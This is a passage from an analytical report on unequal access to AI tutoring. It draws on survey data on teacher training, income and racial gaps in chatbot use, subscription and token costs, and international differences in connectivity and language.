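More recent surveys show that many teachers still lack training in AI. A survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit group, found that 85 per cent of American teachers used AI in the 2024–25 school year. Only about half had received any training or information about it from someone at their school, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). The principals surveyed by Campos and Singleton reported staff training in 64 per cent of schools by June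 2025. That figure is higher partly because it includes schools where only some staff have been trained.

The two main sources agree more closely on school rules for AI. In RAND's 2025 surveys, 45 per cent of principals reported a policy on AI, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise but is guidance keeping pace* (2026), and 42 per cent of principals in the Chicago study reported a written one. Teaching pupils to use AI is less common. Among district leaders, 35 per cent said in spring 2025 that their schools trained pupils to use it, and more than 80 per cent of pupils said their teachers had not explicitly taught them how to use it for schoolwork.

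State governments have promoted AI more than they have explained how schools should manage it. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, compared documents from 35 states and Puerto Rico. No state listed parents among the contributors, and five listed students. Of the documents, 86 per cent presented AI as preparation for work, and the same share promoted personalised learning, usually without defining it. They included much less on how a school should build up the staff and skills to do this. A small district with no AI specialist needs this practical help, so vague guidance probably disadvantages it more than it does a large one.

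### State and private schools in England

A study reported by Hale (2026) in *New study claims just 2% of schools in England have AI strategies* found that AI is widely used in day-to-day teaching in England, but only 2 per cent of schools have a formal AI strategy. A school can let every pupil use an AI tutor without a formal strategy, so this figure measures management more than access.

Comparisons of state and private schools mostly concern teachers. The Sutton Trust, a British education charity, reported in 2025 that private-school teachers were more than twice as likely as state-school teachers to have had formal training in AI. The American pattern is the reverse, with private schools lagging behind public ones. The two countries' surveys use different questions, and their private schools differ in size, fees and purpose, so neither result is a reliable guide to the other country.

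Attitudes to AI may differ too. Former state-school pupils were less likely to feel excited about AI at work, according to research by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton UK (The Global Recruiter, *State school leavers less likely to feel excited about AI at work*, 2026). Excitement about AI at work is a poor measure of access to AI tutoring at school, although pupils who have used good tools there may well feel more confident.

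Any difference in access to AI would add to existing gaps. Donald (2026), in *AI and Inequalities in Schools*, cites a government-commissioned review which found that the attainment gap in England grows at every stage of school. Donald chairs the science advisory council of the Department for Education, which is funding the AI tutoring tools aimed at pupils on free school meals. If schools with many such pupils also have the fewest trained teachers, the tools will go to the schools whose staff are least prepared to use them.

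### Cities, small districts and rural schools

Regional differences are less well measured than differences by income. RAND's *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms*, based partly on a survey of 231 American districts in autumn 2023, found that urban districts were the least likely to plan AI training for their teachers. The Chicago finding on district size seems to conflict with this, because small districts are often rural. Both could be true, since a large suburban district has the advantage of size without the problems of a big city. The RAND result is also three years old, from a time when most districts had no AI training.

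In some countries, the basic difficulty is equipment. *Do Teachers Dream of GenAI Widening Educational (In)equality?* (2025), which draws on teachers in the United States, South Africa and Taiwan, describes wide differences in resources between South Africa's urban schools and its township and rural schools. South African teachers also have to adapt AI tools for a country with 12 official languages. Computing is optional there in the last three years of school, and access to it is much better in elite schools than in poor ones. Taiwan's government pays for devices in rural and indigenous schools to reduce similar gaps in resources.

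Only 42 per cent of the educators surveyed for *AI in Pakistani Schools* (2025) thought that all pupils had equal access to AI, and 73 per cent feared that a lack of devices left some behind. Private schools had both more enthusiasts and more teachers who barely used AI, while public school teachers tended to be moderate users. The access figures are teachers' impressions, as the survey did not count which pupils had a working device. They fit the earlier cost calculation, in which a laptop and connection bought only for tutoring cost far more than a year of tokens.

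### Which teenagers use chatbots

Teenagers can use a chatbot at home without their school's permission. The share of American students using AI for homework rose from 48 to 62 per cent between May and December 2025, according to RAND data reported in eSchool News' *AI for homework* (2026). School pupils accounted for most of the rise, as use among college students was fairly steady.

The best breakdown by family income comes from the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, and one parent of each, in autumn 2025. Among the teenagers, 54 per cent had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork, and 10 per cent said they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. The table compares the poorest and richest groups.

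| | Family income under $30,000 | $75,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Teenager does all or most schoolwork with a chatbot's help | 20% | 7% |
| Parent says the teenager uses chatbots | 42% | 54% |
| Parent talks with the teenager about chatbots | 43% | 56% |
| Parent would accept chatbot help with schoolwork | 59% | 59% |

In the middle income group, 15 per cent of teenagers relied on a chatbot for all or most schoolwork. Poorer teenagers were more likely than richer ones to rely on a chatbot this heavily, but less likely to use ChatGPT at all. An earlier Pew report on the same survey found that 62 per cent of teenagers in households earning more than $75,000 used ChatGPT, compared with 52 per cent of those in poorer households, according to Dataconomy.

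Pupils who do most of their schoolwork with a chatbot may be using it to work through problems that nobody at home can explain, or they may be copying the answers. Trials have found that these uses lead to very different results, but Pew's question does not separate them, so heavy use isn't necessarily an advantage. Heavy use also varies by race, at 18 per cent among Black teenagers, 16 per cent among Hispanic teenagers and 6 per cent among White teenagers. Black teenagers were also the most likely to call chatbots extremely or very helpful for schoolwork and to feel confident using them. Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI* presents income and race separately, so readers can't tell how much income explains the racial differences, or how much race explains the income differences.

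The income difference is probably not due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. Pew's margin of error is 3.3 percentage points for the whole sample and larger for smaller groups. If the poorest group contained 150 teenagers, its margin would be about 8 points, so the true share of heavy users might be anywhere from 12 to 28 per cent. Even 12 per cent is above the 7 per cent found among richer teenagers.

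Parents may add to the differences. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) reports on RAND surveys of about 1,000 parents and 1,800 teenagers in 2025 and 2026. AI use rose quickly in both groups, but higher-income parents used it more than lower-income parents and gave their children more encouragement to use it. RAND writes in its summary that these habits "are contributing" to an income gap in teenagers' use of AI for school, but in a shorter description only that they "could contribute". The second wording is more accurate, because a survey can't show that parents' habits cause the gap. Richer parents also tend to have more education, better-equipped homes and children at better-resourced schools, any of which might explain why their children use AI more. The Gates Foundation, which supports the use of AI in education, paid for the research.

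### When the answers disagree

In Pew's survey, 64 per cent of teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51 per cent of parents said their teenager did, and 28 per cent of parents weren't sure. Poorer parents were less likely to discuss chatbots with their children, so they may know less about their children's use. Part of the 12-point difference in the parents' reports could therefore be a difference in what parents know.

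Principals in the Chicago survey estimated that 37 per cent of their pupils used AI for homework help, and 25 per cent for personal tutoring or explanation. The first figure is well below Pew's 54 per cent for schoolwork, partly because the principals' schools include primary schools. Principals also cannot see what pupils do at home.

Another weakness is that the survey relies on principals' memories. Campos and Singleton asked principals whether teachers had been using generative AI by June 2022, more than three years after that date, and 6 per cent said yes. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until late 2022, so although a few teachers may have used earlier writing tools, many of these principals were probably misremembering. These answers form part of the index.

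Surveys also go out of date quickly. Pew surveyed teenagers in September and October 2025, and RAND found that the use of AI for homework rose by 14 percentage points in the seven months to December 2025. A gap measured once may reflect richer families starting earlier, in which case it could close within a year or two. It could last much longer if it comes from what families can afford or what schools can manage. Researchers need to ask the same questions repeatedly, as RAND has begun to do, to tell these explanations apart. They would also need pupils' test scores to find out whether a gap in use becomes a gap in learning.

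### What a subscription adds

A standard paid plan such as Google's AI Pro costs about $240 a year, which is 0.8 per cent of a $30,000 income and 0.3 per cent of a $75,000 income. The plan gives a family higher usage limits, better models, extra features or some mix of these.

The most likely advantages of paying for an AI tool are a model that makes fewer mistakes on hard material and enough usage for a long evening of revision. Features such as extra image generation add little to tutoring, since a pupil working through fractions needs patient, correct answers in text. A year of typed sessions on Claude Haiku 5.5 costs so little in tokens that a company could give it away. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much, so companies have more reason to ration their strongest models.

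The price records suggest how long such an advantage might last. If the price of a given ability falls thirteenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it takes about 21 months to fall 80-fold, from Fable's level to Haiku's:

years = ln 80 ÷ ln 13 = 4.38 ÷ 2.56 ≈ 1.7

At the 5.3-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for science questions, free plans lag paid ones by about 32 months. By this rough estimate, a pupil on a free plan gets what paying pupils had two or three years earlier. The lag persists as free plans improve because the best models improve too. It probably matters more to a 17-year-old studying advanced physics than to a 9-year-old learning long division, since cheap models already handle most primary-school work.

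*Perspectives and potential issues in using artificial intelligence for computer science education* (2025) warns that poorer students may be unable to afford premium subscriptions, and that students who already do well tend to get the most from AI. But it remains unproven that a subscription leads to higher marks. The closest experimental evidence is the one-hour trial of GRE tutoring, which detected no difference in learning between cheap and expensive models but could have missed a moderate one.

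The truss tests suggest that the choice of model could matter, because some models gave in to mistaken students far more often than others. Pupils with little confidence and no adult to ask would be most exposed to this error. A fair test would give paid accounts to randomly chosen pupils and compare their exam results with those of pupils on the free plan. Comparing the marks of pupils who already pay with those who don't would not isolate the effect of the subscription, because families who pay for one are likely to buy other help.

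### Two forecasts

Korchevskyi (2026), in the Fortune commentary *Every child will get AI. Not every child will get a teacher*, predicts that every child will soon have an AI tutor, but only those whose parents can pay will have a human teacher. This is the opposite of the common worry that rich children will have good AI and poor children will have worse AI or none. Korchevskyi, who founded a network of schools in Ukraine and an IT education network that operates in 26 countries, has a business interest in the value of human teaching.

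Differences in support are the best evidence for the first forecast. Richer American districts trained their teachers sooner, and richer parents use AI more and encourage their children to do the same. There is less evidence of differences in the AI itself. The Chicago index varies only slightly with poverty, and American private schools score lower than public ones. The Pew and RAND surveys show who uses chatbots but not whether richer teenagers use better models, which is the part of the forecast that subscriptions would affect. Falling prices should make it easier for free plans to offer models good enough for most schoolwork.

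Korchevskyi bases his argument partly on Pew's finding that heavy chatbot use is most common among the poorest teenagers. He concludes that children from low-income families already use AI more often than others, which is true of heavy use for schoolwork but not of using ChatGPT at all. AI tutoring is also far from universal, since 36 per cent of American teenagers told Pew that they don't use chatbots, and three-quarters of schools have no contract for an AI tutor. His claim that pupils need someone to motivate them has better support. He cites the Turkish trial, where practice with ordinary ChatGPT lowered exam scores by 17 per cent, and Khan's admission that most pupils weren't using Khanmigo.

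The forecast will also come true only if schools replace teachers, and so far they haven't. In the Chicago survey, 88 per cent of principals said that AI never or very rarely took the place of whole-class teaching. Korchevskyi expects shortages and tight budgets to change this. He cites 56,000 unfilled teaching posts in the United States and notes that the federal government now gives priority to AI projects, including AI tutors, when it awards some school grants. Commenters on that policy warned that it could reduce pupils' time with teachers. The Department of Education agreed that the human element mattered but did not change the text.

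The two forecasts are compatible. A rich pupil could have a better model, a trained teacher and a private tutor, while a poor pupil relies on a free chatbot. At British rates, a year of one-to-one tutoring for the hypothetical pupil already costs about ten times as much as a chatbot subscription, so tutoring will remain a luxury long after good models are free. An early sign that Korchevskyi is right would be teachers in poor schools spending fewer hours with pupils after those schools buy AI tutors. A simple way to watch for this would be to repeat Campos and Singleton's question about AI replacing whole-class teaching every year and break down the answers by poverty.

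## International data: unequal access between countries

A tutoring company in Malawi would pay the same $2 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol as one in Norway, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't adjust their list prices for a customer's income. Equal prices don't make access equal, because pupils also need electricity, a device, a connection and a model that works well in their language. The same bill can also be a large part of what a poor country spends on each pupil but a tiny part of what a rich one spends.

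### Internet, phones and schools

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 76 per cent of the world's people use the internet. ITU's *Facts and Figures 2026* shows how access differs by national income.

| | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People using the internet | 93% | 32% |
| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | More than 95% | 57% |
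| People within reach of a 5G network | 86% | 4% |
| Monthly mobile data per subscription | 20 GB | 3.4 GB |

Worldwide, 86 per cent of people aged 15 to 24 use the internet, compared with 74 per cent of everyone else. The gap between urban and rural areas is larger, with 82 per cent of people online in urban areas and 63 per cent in rural areas.

Mobile data has become more affordable but is still expensive in poor countries. The UN's Broadband Commission set a target of 2 per cent of average income for an entry-level plan. The median price is now 1.2 per cent worldwide and 6.1 per cent in the least developed countries. In nine out of ten low-income countries, 5 GB of mobile data cost more than 10 per cent of average monthly income in 2025, according to ITU (2025). For the poorest 40 per cent of people in such countries, the share was about 20 per cent.

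A pupil without internet at home could use an AI tutor at school, if the school has a connection. UNESCO (2023) found that 40 per cent of the world's primary schools, 50 per cent of lower secondary schools and 65 per cent of upper secondary schools were online. More have probably connected since, but the UN Statistics Division's *Quality education* reports that many schools still lack electricity and internet access, particularly in the least developed countries.

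School programmes also miss children who aren't in school. There were 273 million of them in 2024, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Extended Report 2026 Goal 4* (2026), and the number in low-income countries has risen by 29 per cent since 2015.

### Use of AI by country

The most regular international figures on AI use come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. The first three rows of the table below come from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last row comes from *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网 on the next edition.

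| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between the North and the South as widening, which is true in percentage points. The ratio between them has hardly moved, because use has grown at a similar rate in both, by about 5 per cent in the latest quarter.

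Internet access could explain about half of the gap. In the first quarter of 2026, 90.1 per cent of people in the North and 65.7 per cent in the South had access. Dividing AI use by internet access gives 31 per cent of the connected population in the North and 23 per cent in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and its connected people used AI at their present rate, use there would rise from 15.4 to about 21 per cent, closing 5.7 points of the 12.1-point gap. However, Microsoft bases its estimates on usage data from its own products and adjusts them for each country's internet access. This adjustment is part of the reason that countries with poor access get lower AI estimates, so the calculation may exaggerate the role of the internet.

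Google's *AI & Economy ATLAS* found that AI use per person closely follows GDP per person, as 邱 (2026) reports in *AI也有貧富差距？*. But there are large exceptions. The United States ranked 21st in Microsoft's first-quarter figures, at 31.3 per cent, behind Spain at 44.2 per cent and the United Arab Emirates at 70.1 per cent.

AI use also varies widely within the "Global South". Middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Low-income countries account for less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT use, according to its *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026). The widest divide may therefore be between the poorest countries and all the others. None of these figures counts primary-school pupils separately, and Microsoft's excludes everyone under 15, so they are only indirect evidence of who has an AI tutor.

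### The same bill against different incomes

The next table compares three invented countries with average incomes of $60,000, $6,000 and $600 per person, where the government spends a tenth of average income on each pupil. Readers can calculate the figures for a real country by dividing each price by that country's average income or spending per pupil.

| | Rich | Middle-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|
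| Average income per person | $60,000 | $6,000 | $600 |
| Public spending per pupil | $6,000 | $600 | $60 |
| $240 chatbot subscription, share of income | 0.4% | 4% | 40% |
| $18.14 of tokens (middle model), share of pupil spending | 0.3% | 3% | 30% |
| $0.91 of tokens (cheap model), share of pupil spending | 0.015% | 0.15% | 1.5% |

For the low-income country, the shares are 240 ÷ 600 = 40 per cent, 18.14 ÷ 60 = 30 per cent and 0.91 ÷ 60 = 1.5 per cent. A family of five with average incomes would have a total of $3,000 a year, so one shared subscription would take 8 per cent of it.

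A company can charge less in poorer countries, but even at a quarter of the usual price, a year's subscription would cost $60, a tenth of average income per person. A discount also doesn't help families who can't pay online. Companies can choose not to offer their service in a country, or withdraw it later. The Commonwealth of Learning's *Technical Annex for Sovereign Education* (2026), written for ministries in developing countries, lists service availability and unpredictable costs among the risks of relying on commercial subscriptions.

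Falling token prices matter more to the poor country than to the rich one. If the price of matching the middle model's accuracy falls 5.3-fold in a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found for science questions, the poor country's token bill drops from 30 to about 6 per cent of public spending per pupil. The rich country's drops from 0.3 to 0.06 per cent, which would hardly affect a school's decision.

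The World Bank warns that assistants built on language models are particularly expensive to run at scale, and that companies are selling below cost to gain customers. This is a serious objection to a programme using the middle model, but a weaker one for the cheap model, because even if its price tripled, the tokens would take only 4.5 per cent of the low-income country's spending per pupil.

If 5 GB of mobile data a month cost a tenth of average income, it would come to $60 a year in the low-income country, 66 times as much as the cheap model's tokens. A typed tutor needs only a tiny part of that data. The pupil and tutor write about 4,000 tokens per session, or roughly 16 kilobytes of plain English text, which comes to 1.7 megabytes over 108 sessions. The tutor's maker resends the conversation to the model from its own servers, so the repeated input doesn't use the pupil's data.

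An app's images, menus and updates can easily use more data than the conversation itself. Voice also uses more data than text. Half an hour of sound at 24 kilobits a second takes 5.4 megabytes, or nearly 600 megabytes a year, which is only about an eighth of one month's 5 GB plan. A family that already buys data could therefore use a well-designed tutor for almost nothing extra. Low data use does not help a family without a phone or network coverage.

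### The language penalty

The same conversation can cost more in one language than in another because providers usually charge by the token. Software called a tokeniser splits text into tokens using a fixed list of pieces. Developers build the list from a large collection of text and give common sequences of letters their own tokens. If most of the collection is English, a common English word is usually one token, while a common word in Yoruba or Lao may be split into several.

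Text takes the most tokens when the tokeniser's list of tokens hardly covers its script, because the tokeniser can then use a separate token for each byte. Computers normally store a Latin letter as one byte and a letter in many Asian and African scripts as three. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, an English sentence of 40 characters takes about 10 tokens, while a sentence of 40 three-byte letters could take as many as 120. Tokenisers generally use far fewer tokens than this for languages with plenty of text online.

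If a pupil's language needs three times as many tokens as English, each of the pupil's messages takes 150 tokens and each reply takes 450. The total depends on whether the tutor's standing instructions, which take 1,500 tokens in English, are also in that language.

| Version | Input per session | Output per session | Cheap model, year | Middle model, year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in English | 69,000 | 3,000 | $0.91 | $18.14 |
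| Conversation in the pupil's language, instructions in English | 147,000 | 9,000 | $2.07 | $41.47 |
| Everything in the pupil's language | 207,000 | 9,000 | $2.72 | $54.43 |

The second row's input is 20 × (1,500 + 150) + 190 × (150 + 450) = 147,000 tokens. On the middle model, that version would cost 69 per cent of the low-income country's spending per pupil, compared with 30 per cent in English. The pupils who need the extra tokens are therefore in the schools with the least money to pay for them.

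The penalty also slows replies. A reply that takes a model four seconds to write in English would take about 12 seconds in a language that needs three times as many tokens. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides expected students to stop asking questions at ten seconds.

Keeping the instructions in English cuts the middle model's bill by about a quarter in this example. A company can also save by comparing models, since each may use a different tokeniser. Newer tokenisers are not always cheaper, as Anthropic's warning about its recent models shows. A ministry can check the likely cost before signing a contract by counting the tokens in a typical lesson in each language its pupils speak.

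Models have also tended to be less accurate in languages other than English, though the gap has narrowed quickly for some languages. Microsoft compiled results in English and Japanese on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

| Model and test | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU | 70% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 89% | 80% |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 75% | 69% |
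| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 85% | 87% |

Japanese is a favourable case because Japan is rich and publishes a lot of text. Microsoft also reports that scores have risen across 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, but an average can hide a low score in one language. A model that scored 92 per cent in 13 of them and 70 per cent in the other would still average just over 90.

More than three-quarters of the 24 low- and lower-middle-income countries that answered a survey for the World Bank's report said limited AI ability in local languages was an important barrier to using AI in public services. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that countries where most people speak a language with little text online, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict. Laos has since been among the countries where AI use is growing fastest, and its usage share rose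 by 31 per cent between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft thinks better language support helped drive growth across Asia.

An AI tutor's fluent English explanation of fractions is of little use to an eight-year-old who speaks only Chichewa. Devex's *Why AI can't transform classrooms until it learns local languages* argues that AI tools cannot transform education in poorer countries until they support the languages pupils speak.

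### Phones, shared devices and local models

The World Bank promotes what it calls small AI, cheap tools for specific tasks that people can use through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. In low-income countries, phone ownership exceeds internet use by about 25 percentage points, so messages and calls could reach many people who are offline. ITU counts phone owners aged ten and over but doesn't say how many are children, and some pupils might have to borrow a parent's phone.

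Some AI tutors run on messaging apps, as Rori did in the Ghanaian trial. The consultancy Africa Practice says FoondaMate, a study tool on WhatsApp and Messenger, has helped more than a million students with cheap phones and little data. These apps still need an internet connection, but they use much less data than a website full of pictures.

Ordinary text messages don't need the internet, but they could cost far more than the model. A message holds 160 characters in the Latin alphabet, or slightly fewer when a phone joins several together. A 150-token reply would take four messages and the pupil's 50 tokens would take two, so a session of 20 exchanges would take 120 messages, and a year of sessions would take nearly 13,000. At an assumed price of one cent each, they would cost about $130 a year, more than 140 times the cheap model's token bill. In most other scripts a message holds only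 70 characters, which roughly doubles the number of messages needed. Tutoring by text message would require much shorter conversations, or a phone company willing to carry the messages for free.

Pupils also need to be able to read to use a typed tutor. The Wheeler Institute's *The Edge of Equity* cites the World Bank's finding that most ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries can't read a simple text. These children need a tutor that speaks, and even Google's cheaper voice model would cost about $40 per pupil a year, two-thirds of what the hypothetical low-income country spends on each pupil.

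Sharing devices lowers the cost per pupil. Suppose that a school buys 30 phones at $60 each, which last three years, and ten classes of 30 take turns with them for an hour and a half a week:

30 × $60 ÷ 3 years ÷ 300 pupils = $2 per pupil per year

The phones would be in use for 15 hours a week. Sharing can also make an internet connection cheap. According to ITU's *Affordability of ICT services* (2025), fixed broadband, where it is available, costs more than a quarter of average income in a low-income country. In the invented country that is at least $150 a year, far more than most families could afford, but only 50 cents per pupil in a school of 300. Some ordinary lines may not be able to serve 30 pupils at once, although text needs very little capacity.

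A school without a reliable internet connection could run an open-weight model on its own computer. The Commonwealth of Learning's *Frugal AI* describes a system for teachers that runs on a local server, keeps working if a disaster cuts off the internet, and exchanges data when the connection returns. A $3,000 computer that lasted four years would cost $2.50 per pupil per year in a school of 300 and $25 in a school of 30, before electricity and repairs. In the larger school, a cheap hosted model and a shared broadband line would cost about $1.41 per pupil, so a local model is mainly useful for schools that can't get a connection.

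Local models bring other difficulties. In Lane and Kageler's tests, models small enough to run on a phone made false or misleading statements far more often than larger ones. The World Bank warns that computers a government runs itself can be less secure than a well-run international cloud service if nobody has the skills to maintain them. It also reports that the share of leading new models released openly has fallen steadily since 2020, so there may be fewer to choose from in future.

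### Tutoring or other school spending

Cheap tutoring ought to help most where teachers are scarce. Education International (2026), a federation of teachers' unions, summarises UNESCO's *Global Education Monitoring Report 2026* as finding that only 11 per cent of low-income countries require a bachelor's degree for primary teaching. The World Bank notes that pupils can gain a great deal from teaching matched to what they already know, especially in crowded classes with a wide range of ability. One teacher can't teach 60 pupils individually, but software could give each of them a different exercise.

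The Bank's report summarises a review of randomised experiments in China, Ghana, Nigeria, Turkey and the United States. On average, 30 sessions of AI tutoring raised scores by 0.12 SD. This average comes from 17 estimates in only six studies, and six of the 17 are from Saga Education, an American programme that alternates lessons from a human tutor with practice on a computer. The three estimates from Ghana and Nigeria are all positive and average 0.29 SD, but pupils in both countries also got extra teaching time. The Bank cautions that published results from a few small pilots may exaggerate the typical effect.

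The Bank converts the 0.12 SD into at least 0.56 years of schooling by counting one standard deviation as 4.7 years of ordinary teaching in low- and middle-income countries. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *People-centred AI in education*, a World Bank education specialist uses the same method to equate the Nigerian programme's six weeks with 1.5 to 2 years. These figures look large partly because an ordinary year in such schools adds only about 0.21 SD (1 ÷ 4.7). A programme of textbooks or structured lesson plans would look just as impressive after the same conversion.

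The main argument against relying on AI where teachers are scarce is that the successful programmes used teachers. The World Bank concludes that AI tutoring works best alongside them. A 2024 study in Sierra Leone found that teachers needed guidance before they were comfortable with AI tools, even when the tool was a chat in a familiar messaging app. A country that can't staff its classrooms may also struggle to train and supervise people for a tutoring programme. The Bank also says AI tools could make teaching a less attractive job, which would worsen the shortage, though nobody has measured this.

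Older technology is another possible use of the money. Almost 40 countries use radio lessons, according to UNESCO, and in Mexico a programme of televised lessons with support in class raised secondary enrolment by 21 per cent. Radio and television can teach pupils who have no internet connection, and pupils don't have to type questions, but the lessons can't respond to a pupil's mistakes.

Published comparisons can't settle the choice yet. eTrade for all, a website on digital trade and development, describes the evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI in education in low- and middle-income countries as very limited. A rough calculation can show what an alternative would have to achieve. It uses 30 half-hour sessions, the cheap model in English, the shared phones and broadband from the examples above, and an adult paid an assumed $3 an hour to supervise 30 pupils.

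| Item | Cost per pupil |
|---|---|
| Tokens for 30 sessions | $0.25 |
| Shared phones | $2.00 |
| Shared broadband | $0.50 |
| Supervision (15 hours × $3 ÷ 30 pupils) | $1.50 |
| Total | $4.25 |

If pupils gain 0.12 SD, each 0.01 SD costs 35 cents. If they gain only 0.06 SD, as in the Tennessee trial, it costs 71 cents. Structured lesson plans at $2 per pupil would need a gain of just under 0.06 SD to match the 35-cent figure, and textbooks costing $1 would need about 0.03 SD.

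The total leaves out electricity, repairs, teacher training, theft and the cost of building the tutor, any of which could be larger than the token bill. Free tokens would reduce the total by only 6 per cent, so further price falls would do little to change which option is better. The results depend much more on the size of the learning gain and on whether the school already has power, phones and a connection. A school with all three could try tutoring for $1.75 per pupil, but one without electricity would first have to pay for a supply.

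A ministry could learn more from a randomised trial than from either side's calculations. It could randomly assign schools to AI tutoring, textbooks or structured lessons, spend the same amount per pupil on each, and give every school the same examination a year later. The trial would need to include schools that are hard to supply or connect, because testing only well-equipped city schools would favour AI tutoring.
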